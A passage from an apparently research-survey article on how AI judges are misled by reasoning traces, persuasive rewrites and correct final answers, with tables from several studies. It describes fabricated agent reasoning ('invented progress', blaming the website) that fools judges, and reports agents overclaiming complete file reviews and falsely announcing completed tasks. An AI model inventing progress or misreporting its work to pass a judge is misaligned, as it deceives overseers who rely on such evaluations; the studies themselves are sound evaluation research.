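| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 61.6% → 62.2% | 61.2% → 52.6% | 46.0% → 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 14.0% → 10.4% | 11.8% → 8.8% | 48.8% → 69.8% |
| *Share actually right* | *23.2%* | *31.2%* | *35.6%* | *46.4%* |

The weak judge became much more lenient every time. The strong judges had no consistent reaction to reasoning from the Qwen3 models. When GPT-4o saw the reasoning, it accepted slightly fewer of Qwen3-8B's answers but more of the answers from the other two models. Claude's acceptance rate dropped sharply only for Qwen3-8B's answers, from 43.0% to 18.8%. It already rejected most of the larger models' answers without seeing any reasoning, even though more of those answers were right. The experiment's design doesn't explain why Claude's acceptance rate without reasoning fell from 43.0% for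 Qwen3-8B to 14.0% for a larger model, so the sharp drop with Qwen3-8B is a poor basis for general claims about strong judges.

All the judges became more lenient when they saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%, and its agreement with the answer key fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%, and its false rejection rate also rose, from 8% to 22%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted nearly all of its own answers, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B accepted nearly all of them too, which makes favouring its own work an unlikely explanation for its leniency.

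Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces seem plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. They did not test this, for example by rewriting its traces in Qwen3-8B's style. Whatever the cause, a judge that isn't swayed by a weak model's reasoning may still accept a strong model's errors. The abstract in the conference record describes strong judges as more selective than weak ones but omits this result.

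### Judging its own answer

In a further test, Tu and colleagues had the three Qwen3 models answer factual questions and then immediately judge their own answers. They compared these judgments with those the same model made as an outsider on the same kind of answer.

| Model | Share of its answers that were right | Accepted as outsider, reasoning hidden | Accepted as outsider, reasoning visible | Accepted when judging itself |
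|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.6% | 53.7% | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.9% | 85.1% | 83.9% | 79.5% |

The models were about as lenient when judging themselves as when judging as outsiders who could read the reasoning. Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient towards work in their own turn, but these results show no sign of that. Tu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning misleads judges whether or not they wrote it. This fits the two smaller models but not Qwen3-32B, which accepted the most answers when the reasoning was hidden. The experiment also didn't test models judging themselves with their reasoning hidden, so it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of having just given the answer.

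The effect can also vary widely between samples. Visible reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by 8 points here, compared with 30 points in the main experiment, although both used Natural Questions. Its balanced accuracy even rose, from about 66% to 68%.

### Four irrelevant sentences

To find out what in the reasoning affected the judges, Tu and colleagues added four sentences of true but irrelevant general knowledge to the beginning or end of Qwen3-8B's traces. These included the facts that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that adults typically have 206 bones. They also tried false versions, in which the Earth takes 100 days and adults have 100 bones. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right.

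| Judge | Accepted, reasoning hidden | Original reasoning | True sentences first | True sentences last | False sentences first | False sentences last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
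| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Four true sentences at the beginning of the trace were enough to cancel the leniency that the reasoning had caused in the two Qwen3 judges, so these judges were reacting to the trace's content and not just its presence. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, accepted almost everything.

The strong judges overreacted to the added sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0% of the answers, so it rejected at least 98% of the correct ones. GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of them. The added sentences had no bearing on whether the answer was correct, so the judges did poorly by the standard they were given. However, a person might also distrust an answer whose reasoning suddenly mentions the boiling point of water.

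Tu and colleagues interpret the true sentences as a test of fluency and the false ones as a test of factuality. But the true sentences are themselves fluent, and adding them disrupts the text's relevance. Making the sentences false usually had a smaller and less regular effect than adding them. When the sentences came first, making them false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by another 13 points but raised GPT-4o's by 5. When Tu and colleagues made the sentences false a few at a time, more falsehoods did not consistently lead to more rejections.

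Position mattered more, and in most cases the same sentences did much more damage at the beginning than at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who finds a mistake early in an argument and stops trusting the rest. Inserts at the start also did the most damage in Li and Goyal's tests, where models continued the reasoning instead of judging it. The judging results are harder to interpret because they combine right and wrong answers into one acceptance rate.

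### Newer judges and questions about images

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer among the leading models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 14 judges that take images as well as text, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The questions were about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. A judge could in principle check each answer against the image and ignore the explanation.

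GPT-5.4 mini wrote 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 right. Cai and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed the text shown with it. They used the model's reasoning trace, an explanation the model wrote after answering, and versions of the trace rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques. As controls, they used generic text that could go with any image and a trace from a different question. The table gives averages over all 14 judges.

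| What came with the answer | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 70.1% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 54.5% | 25.1% |
| Trace from a different question | 25.5% | 54.0% |

Any explanation that supported the answer made judges more likely to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Generic text did not, so the judges weren't just responding to the presence of an explanation. A reasoning trace from a different question made them reject over half of the right answers, much as the irrelevant sentences did in Tu and colleagues' test. Deliberate persuasion had no more effect than ordinary reasoning. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with how much less often judges rejected wrong answers.

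The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. Judges chose among four ratings, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". When judges had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time after reading a plausible one. With generic text instead, they accepted it 10% of the time, which roughly indicates how often verdicts change for other reasons.

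The effect varied widely between judges. The false acceptance rate rose by about 20 points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. It fell for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more answers with almost any added text, including generic text, and the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also did so with generic text. On a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, explanations made it more lenient. Neither model's results are good evidence that the newest judges use reasoning well.

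Being able to answer a question only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations for wrong answers. The judges averaged 93.2% when they answered 70 easy questions themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when no explanation was given, and 77% when a persuasive explanation was included. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about 7 points when explanations were added.

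Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but unevenly. The share of wrong answers rejected rose by 22.7 percentage points for one 12-billion-parameter model and fell by 1 point for another model. Cai and colleagues also had judges work out their own answer first, which helped less with wrong answers. The format of the response also mattered. When they converted the four verbal ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14. The increase was 0.08 to 0.15 when judges gave a number instead or reasoned before the verdict, and 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed a single response.

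These figures are somewhat uncertain because there were few questions and some of the judges' apparent errors are probably errors in the answer key. When four people checked a sample of 59 usable items, a majority agreed with the key on 93.2% of them. The explanations were also much shorter than many reasoning traces, at 80 to 100 words.

### More lenient or less discerning

A judge can accept more wrong answers because it has lowered its standard for accepting anything, or because it has become worse at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues separate these with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying decisions under uncertainty:

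d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily.

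For example, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers and 20.7% of the right ones when it saw only the answers, which gives a d′ of 0.58 and a c of −0.53. With reasoning traces, it rejected 12.5% of the wrong answers and 2.4% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.83 and a c of −1.56. It became far more lenient, but by d′ it did not get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy still fell from 60% to 55%, because balanced accuracy also depends on how strict the judge is.

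Across all 14 judges, reasoning traces lowered c by 0.45 on average, a clear shift towards leniency. Discrimination (d′) rose by 0.09 on average, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.10 to +0.31) includes both a small loss and a moderate gain.

The same calculation gives a different picture of Tu and colleagues' results, though some of the counts are small. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions, Claude's d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 while its c rose from −0.4 to +0.6, so it mainly became stricter. With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, Claude's d′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.4 and GPT-4o's from 2.5 to 0.7, so both judges became much less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 even though its balanced accuracy fell, but the 1.7 is based on only five rejected answers, four wrong and one right.

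The two studies may differ partly because Cai and colleagues' judges were poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones even without the reasoning. Their average error rates with the answer alone correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5. In the other study, GPT-4o and Claude could identify most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers until they saw its reasoning.

### Work without an answer key

Both studies used questions with a reference answer. Essays, stories and advice usually have none, so experimenters can't calculate a false acceptance rate for them in the same way. They can still test whether a judge's preference changes when the work stays the same.

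*The Silent Judge* (2025) did this with labels instead of reasoning. Judges compared pairs of responses, including pieces of creative writing, with one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first piece of writing by 16 percentage points, and how often a Gemini judge chose it by 4 points. Both judges favoured the newer label, but their written justifications never mentioned the labels. This shows that judges of open-ended work can respond to text that accompanies it. However, the labels contained no argument, so we can't infer much about reasoning traces from the size of the effect.

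Some developers score the reasoning and the answer separately. *EAPO* (2026) trains a model for medical consultations and uses one judge prompt for the thinking block and another for the visible answer. The first prompt instructs the judge to ignore the final response and grade the reasoning on its logic, medical accuracy, range of diagnoses, and depth. Separate scoring can keep fluent reasoning from raising the answer's score, provided that the judge's input for the answer leaves out the thinking block.

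## Judging the same work under different narration

Cai and colleagues kept an answer fixed and changed the explanation next to it. Researchers can do the same with an agent, a language model that carries out tasks through actions such as clicking and typing on websites. An agent usually writes reasoning before each action, and a judge may read all of it when deciding whether the agent completed the task. If researchers change only the reasoning and the verdict changes, the reasoning must be responsible.

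*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applies this design to web agents. It represents an agent's record as a series of steps (oᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is what the agent saw (usually a screenshot), cᵢ is its reasoning and aᵢ is its action. The researchers rewrote every cᵢ and left every oᵢ and aᵢ unchanged. Rewriting the reasoning can't change whether the agent succeeded, so a judge that relied on the actions and screenshots would give both versions the same verdict.

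In one task, an agent had to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April, but it clicked 31 March instead of 30 March. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote that it needed to select 30 March, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the task a failure. When the reasoning was rewritten to claim that the agent had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date, the judge called the task a success, although the record still showed the agent clicking 31 March.

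### Five ways to rewrite the reasoning

The researchers first ran a less controlled test with two agents built on GPT-5 mini, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. Both completed about the same share of 50 tasks, but judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points (GLM-4.1V, a small open model) and 22.9 points (GPT-4o). Part of each gap is probably leniency the judge would show any agent. An instruction about tone can also change what an agent does, so in the main experiment the researchers rewrote the reasoning after the agents had finished.

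That experiment used 800 trajectories (complete records of an agent's attempt) from 659 tasks, and nine judges that accept images as input. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in five ways. Two changed only the presentation, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems that never occurred, or reinterpreting the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fulfil it.

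The main measures are the change in the false acceptance rate and the flip rate:

flip rate = P(judge accepts after rewriting | judge correctly rejected before)

The flip rate leaves out failures that the judge had already accepted, since rewriting could not make those verdicts any worse.

The success labels are a weak point. A benchmark supplied 300 of them and GPT-5 the other 500. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all 50 tasks in a check, but the scores reported for other models on those tasks are only possible if two or four of them were successes. The check is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises success, whereas the reported error rates for the full set correspond to 440 successes and 360 failures. Wrong labels would distort the judges' starting error rates more than they would distort the measured effect of rewriting, because both versions of a trajectory have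 the same label.

### Invented progress and confident tone

Invented progress was the most effective strategy on average. It raised the false acceptance rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, while a more confident tone raised it by 5 to 10 points. Making the agent sound careful had relatively little effect. The table shows four of the nine judges. The last two columns give the increase in points from invented progress, first with the ordinary instructions and then with a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly.

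| Judge | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted, original reasoning | Increase from invented progress | Increase with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.2% | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 90.7% | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

GPT-4o's flip rate was 41.8%, which means it accepted about 107 of the 255 failures it had correctly rejected. The overall increase implies that only about 8 verdicts changed in the other direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of the flips.

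According to the abstract, rewriting can raise false acceptances "by up to 90%", which is a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate nearly doubled, from 29.2% to about 56.5%, a rise of 27.3 points. A relative increase can make a good judge look bad if its original rate was very low. When the rewritten reasoning blamed the website, o4-mini's false acceptance rate rose by 117%, but this was only 7.5 points, and o4-mini still rejected about 86% of the failures.

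The modest effect of tone fits other results. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect maths solutions and found that all 14 judges gave inflated scores, though the increase for GPT-4o, the most robust, was at most 4.2%. Cai and colleagues found that deliberate persuasion added nothing to the effect of ordinary reasoning. Judges seem to be much more vulnerable to false statements about what happened than to a confident tone.

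Difficulty with screenshots explains some of the effect. When the researchers replaced each screenshot with a written description, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 17.5 points instead of 27.3. But the judge still often accepted the agent's claims even when the contrary evidence was in plain text. In other cases, judges lowered the requirements by counting a systematic effort as a completed task, or by accepting a workaround such as a contact form after the agent attributed the problem to the website.

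### Warnings, rubrics and more judging

The warning told judges to base their verdict on the actions and screenshots. It more than halved the increase in false acceptance rates for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but barely helped Pixtral-12B. The researchers also tried a rubric, in which the judge listed the task's key requirements and then checked each one. The rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. With either remedy, several judges' false acceptance rates still rose by 10 points or more.

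More computation helped a little when GPT-4o judged each trajectory several times and the researchers took the majority verdict. With 32 verdicts instead of 4, the increase caused by invented progress fell from about 93% to 84%. These must be relative figures, since a rate that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 points. In absolute terms, the increase fell from about 27 points to 25. Voting cancels out errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but it can't correct for a false claim that the judge accepts nearly every time. Voting worked better against a confident tone, where the relative increase fell from 23% to 15%.

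Longer reasoning by the judge reduced the effect of narration more. When Claude Sonnet 4 could reason for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the increase from invented progress fell from about 36% to 22% (apparently also relative increases). The increase from a confident tone fell from 23% to 12% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and larger budgets helped less.

### What hiding the reasoning costs

The simplest defence against false reasoning is to hide the reasoning from the judge. When the researchers tried this on the original, unaltered trajectories, recall fell by up to about 13 points, with the largest drop for o4-mini. Precision, the share of accepted trajectories that are real successes, did not improve much.

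For o4-mini, a 13-point drop in recall means rejecting about 57 more of the 440 real successes. If its precision stayed the same, it would accept about 19 failures instead of 23. Hiding the reasoning therefore does more harm than good when the reasoning is honest. That seems true even when the reasoning is dishonest, because invented progress in every failed trajectory would make o4-mini accept only about 27 more failures. GPT-4o would accept about 98 more under the same conditions, so the case for hiding the reasoning is stronger with a judge that is easily misled.

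The researchers suggest that recall falls because judges misinterpret actions when they don't know what the agent intended. The action log supports this. In a shopping task, the search box is element 1604, and the agent's original reasoning explains that it will use the box to look for black dress shoes. Without that reasoning, a judge has to match numbered elements to things in the screenshots and work out why the agent chose them. A correct but indirect route to the goal could then look like an error. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, which could be done by keeping a short statement of intent and removing the rest of the reasoning.

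### Whether the remedies only make judges stricter

The researchers conclude that warning judges or hiding the reasoning mostly makes them stricter, without helping them tell real progress from false claims. Across judges and remedies, lower flip rates came with lower recall. Warning judges or hiding the reasoning reduced the flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but recall fell by 10 to 20 points.

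The signal detection model that Cai and colleagues used gives a rough estimate of what strictness alone would do. If GPT-4o became stricter but no better at discriminating, and its recall fell by 10 to 20 points, the increase from invented progress would shrink from 27 points to between 22 and 17. The warning reduced it to 18, so strictness alone could explain the improvement if recall fell by nearly 20 points. If recall fell by much less, the warning must also have helped GPT-4o discriminate.

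Hiding the reasoning appears to make the judge stricter but also less able to tell success from failure, because it removes useful information along with any false claims. If o4-mini's precision stayed the same, its d′, which measures this ability, would fall from about 2.4 to 2.1.

When shown the original reasoning, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini accepted the fewest failures, and the researchers found both more robust than most judges. They were stricter than GPT-4o but also more accurate, with balanced accuracies of 87% and 88% against 81%. A better judge can resist false claims with less loss of recall than a warning causes. The researchers attribute this to better use of the screenshots.

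Better instructions might also help, but the evidence is weak. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly revise a judge's rubric using attempts with known outcomes. On new customer-service tasks, the false acceptance rate fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the revised one, and no correct verdict became wrong. This is consistent with the judge getting better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, but the difference came from only three attempts, and the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant.

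### Deliberation without substance

Invented progress gives a judge false information about the work, while a different kind of test adds text that sounds like thinking but contains little or no information. In *The Emperor's New Chain-of-Thought*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used such text to compare ordinary models with reasoning models as judges. (This team wrote none of the Wang papers cited earlier.) In a later, expanded version covering seven ordinary models and ten reasoning models, they called the text's effect on judges "fake reasoning bias".

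Each judge chose the better of two responses. Four sets of questions were about preferences, such as which reply was more helpful or truthful, and four were about facts. In one version of the test, a phrase such as "wait… wait" or "Let me think" appeared just before the wrong response. In the other, a false argument for the wrong response appeared after both responses. The argument was an appeal to experts, a series of steps, or a pretended change of mind.

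The table gives average accuracy on two sets of questions, one about truthfulness and one about chemistry. Wang and colleagues considered each the most vulnerable set of its kind. A judge that guessed at random would average 50%.

| Added text | Truthfulness: ordinary | Truthfulness: reasoning | Chemistry: ordinary | Chemistry: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 63% | 78% | 76% |
| Phrases of deliberation (average) | 56% | 57% | 71% | 72% |
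| Appeal to experts | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Argument in several steps | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| Pretended change of mind | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

Empty phrases lowered accuracy somewhat, but false arguments about chemistry lowered it far more. With those arguments, the ordinary models fell below chance, so they must often have accepted the arguments' conclusions. The appeal to experts contained no reasoning, only a claim about what experts believe. A judge that can't solve the chemistry problem might reasonably give that claim some weight, so this result may reflect trust in a false report more than a preference for text that looks like reasoning.

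Wang and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning models are more susceptible than ordinary ones. They base it on how many verdicts stayed the same after the phrases were added, which on the preference sets averaged 80% for ordinary models and 75% for reasoning models. But a verdict can also change from wrong to right, or by chance when a model reasons afresh. On history questions, adding "let me think" changed 26% of the verdicts of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, and its accuracy rose by 3 points. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with repeated runs on unaltered text, which would show how many verdicts change without the added phrases.

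However, the phrases lowered the reasoning models' accuracy less, by an average of 3.8 points over all eight sets, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary models. Reasoning models also resisted the false chemistry arguments much better, though the two groups did about equally badly on truthfulness. The reasoning models in this study look somewhat safer as judges of factual questions.

Warning models against superficial reasoning helped mainly with facts. It raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 9 points on chemistry with added phrases, but changed it by between −5 and +1 points on truthfulness. The study also reports that asking reasoning models to reflect on their own thinking lowered their average accuracy on truthfulness by up to 8 points. Almost all of that loss comes from one model, o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine averaged about 65% with and without the instruction.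 The 99% score is suspicious because the added phrase was supposed to favour the wrong response.

### From rewritten reasoning to ordinary reasoning

Rewriting an agent's reasoning gives good evidence that false reasoning can change a judge's verdict, but not that agents often write such reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* used one model to rewrite the reasoning at every step of a trajectory, and measured the effect only on failed trajectories. An agent that exaggerated its progress would presumably also do so when it succeeded, which might help the judge recognise more of its real successes.

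The effect on an actual evaluation depends on how often agents make false claims. If a tenth of failed trajectories contained invented progress as convincing as that in the rewritten ones, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate would rise by about 2.7 points instead of 27. The rate could go much higher if developers trained agents on such a judge's verdicts, since the training would reward false claims that the judge accepted. The researchers raise this possibility but did not train any agents to test it.

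Agents do make false claims without anyone asking them to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files that fitted within their context windows, and checked which files each agent opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, its final report explicitly claimed a complete review. The figure covers only final reports, so it can't be used to estimate how often step-by-step reasoning contains such claims, but it makes invented progress look much less artificial.

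Judges have trouble with such claims even when nobody has rewritten them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that told users a task was complete when the database showed otherwise. Five judges had to distinguish these false successes from real ones. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success, with 0.5 being the score for guessing.

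| What the judge saw | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0.488 | 0.576 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| None of the agent's own words | 0.545 | 0.605 |

No judge scored above 0.640 under any instructions. Hiding the agent's words may have helped slightly, but each comparison used only about 200 trajectories, so changes this small could be due to chance. In a preliminary test closer to *Gaming the Judge*, Advani rewrote the closing messages of agents that had admitted failure to make them sound confident. This changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

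Hiding the agent's words did little harm in Advani's comparison, whereas hiding the reasoning of web agents clearly lowered recall. One likely reason is that both groups in Advani's comparison claimed success, so the claims could not help a judge tell them apart. In their original reasoning, the web agents described what they were trying to do at each step and probably sometimes mentioned problems. The effect of hiding the reasoning therefore depends on how differently agents write when they succeed and when they fail.

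## Grading the reasoning itself when the answer is correct

The judges of web agents only had to decide whether an agent had completed its task. A teacher marking homework, or a developer training a reasoning model, may also want to know whether the steps are sound. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Tu and colleagues consider this the most critical case, and point out that developers usually train reasoning models to reach correct answers without supervising the steps.

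Correct answers fairly often come with flawed reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still ended in the right answer. Judges may overlook such steps because the result is right, a bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight".

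### Four ways to break a solution

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of solutions on which a grader can't do well just by checking the answer. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions, mainly from GSM8K and MATH, and produced 1,001 broken solutions that kept the original answer. They used four kinds of flaw:

- Missing premise: they deleted a fact from the question, so the solution uses a number that comes from nowhere.
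- Shuffled reasoning: they put the steps in random order.
- Missing reasoning: they removed an essential step.
- Circular reasoning: a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the solution in academic language that asserts the answer without deriving it.

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The models also graded two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with bad reasoning and wrong answers. Finally, they solved the original problems, and 195 people did smaller versions of all four tasks.

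| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Give a sound solution full marks | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Mark down bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Mark down broken reasoning with the right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did well on everything except solutions with faulty reasoning and correct answers. OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of these, and GPT-5 caught 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best at 83.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9%.

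Gemini 3 Flash had written the solutions with wrong answers, so a grader might have recognised them by their style. Sun and colleagues therefore had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. Four of the five models they retested still caught at least 93% of these, but Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 97.4% to 88.8%. Style may have helped that model a little, but it can't explain most of the difference between the two kinds of broken solution.

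### How people compare

Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all based on GSM8K. They were only 6.3 points less accurate at grading broken solutions than at solving problems. They also took less time to grade than to solve, whereas the models wrote more tokens when grading broken solutions than when solving problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that the gap between solving and grading is much smaller in people than in the models.

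But people were also harsher. They marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, and a harsh grader catches some broken solutions by accident. The d′ measure that Cai and colleagues used accounts for this. People's d′ for telling broken solutions from sound ones is about 1.6. GPT-5 marked down between 3.4% and 9.5% of the sound solutions, which puts its d′ between 1.4 and 1.9. Claude Fable 5's d′ is at least 2.3.

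By this measure, GPT-5 was about as good as people at telling sound solutions from broken ones but more lenient, and Fable 5 was better than people. The comparison is rough because the models also graded harder problems and pooling people with different standards lowers their d′. Still, GPT-5 solves far more of the problems than people do, so its lack of a clear advantage in spotting broken solutions is odd.

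### Solving first, then confirming

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to answer confirmation bias, in which a grader works out the answer, sees that the solution has the same one, and then overlooks or excuses faulty steps. They looked for evidence in the graders' reasoning and internal activations, and in the effect of changing how a grader represents the answer.

One of their examples of an excuse is a circular solution to a problem about how many toy trucks Jeff has, given that he has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. If t is the number of trucks, then t + 2t = 60, so t = 20. The circular solution cites invented rules, such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and declares that the number must be 20. It adds that 20 is the only integer that completes the set of 60 when doubled to give the number of cars.

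GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gave this solution full marks. According to the summary of its reasoning, it treated the remark about doubling as equivalent to t + 2t = 60 and dismissed the invented rules as unnecessary. Sun and colleagues call this forced rationalization, because the student never wrote the equation. But Astra's reading has some basis, because the remark states the equation in words and 20 satisfies it, which makes it a valid check of the answer. A strict teacher would still deduct marks, because the solution doesn't show how to find 20 or why no other number would work.

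Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 label each grader's reasoning to measure how often graders behave this way. The labels recorded whether the grader solved the problem first or went through the steps, and whether it missed the flaw, excused it or penalised it. Graders solved the problem first in a substantial share of cases, and they missed or excused flaws far more often when the answer was right.

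The first label is not very reliable. In a check of 100 cases, Haiku labelled 47 graders as solving first, and the human annotator agreed with only 29 of those labels. Haiku's instructions also made failing to examine the student's steps properly part of the definition of solving first. There was no separate category for a grader that solved the problem and then checked each step carefully, so the labels can't show that solving first causes the failures.

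### Probes of the graders' activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal values. Sun and colleagues trained probes on sound solutions that the model had accepted and broken ones that it had rejected. On gpt-oss-20b, the best probe was right about 89% of the time on new solutions of these kinds, but less than half the time on broken solutions that the model had accepted.

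Sun and colleagues also tracked the probe's estimate of the probability that the solution was sound as the model wrote its evaluation. For the broken solutions that the model accepted, the estimate began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. They interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's representation of bad reasoning.

The probes could be predicting the model's coming verdict rather than detecting whether a solution is valid. In the training groups, every sound solution got a favourable verdict and every broken one an unfavourable verdict, so a probe that only predicted the verdict would do equally well on them. Such a probe would also fail on exactly the solutions the model misjudged, and its estimate would rise as the model approached a favourable verdict.

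Another probe, trained on all three groups, is more useful because it distinguishes between the kinds of flaw. The table compares how often two open models and the probe detected each flaw.

| Flaw | gpt-oss-20b: verdict | gpt-oss-20b: probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict | Qwen3-235B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
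| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

The models' activations contain clear information about whether a solution was shuffled, but their verdicts mostly don't reflect it. A model might detect the strange order without treating it as an error. GPT-5.4 did this explicitly when grading a shuffled solution to a problem about a man watching a 52-hour show. It called the order "not ideal", found no real logical flaw and gave full marks.

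### Whether the right answer causes the failure

In the third analysis, Sun and colleagues took broken solutions that a model had accepted and made copies with the final answer increased by 1. They then replaced the model's internal values at the original answer with the values from the copy. This led gpt-oss-20b to reject the solution in 55.6% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 85.6%. Changing the number in the text had a similar effect, with rejections in 69.8% and 87.3% of cases.

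The answer affects the verdict, as it should, because a competent grader rejects a solution with a wrong answer. In one case, gpt-oss-20b had accepted an empty, jargon-filled simplification of an algebraic expression. After the intervention, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was wrong, but still did not object to the empty reasoning. Qwen3-4B continued to accept about half of its solutions even when the text contained the wrong number, so the right answer can't have been its only reason for accepting them.

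A more direct test would use the same kind of error with right and wrong answers. In the main comparison, solutions with wrong answers contained errors such as bad arithmetic, while those with right answers had missing or shuffled steps. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) come closer in *Beyond the Answer Key*, which uses linear equations. They put a false step in a solution and either carried the error through to a wrong answer or restored the right answer at the end. They also varied whether the solution took a standard route or an unusual but valid one, such as doubling both sides first.

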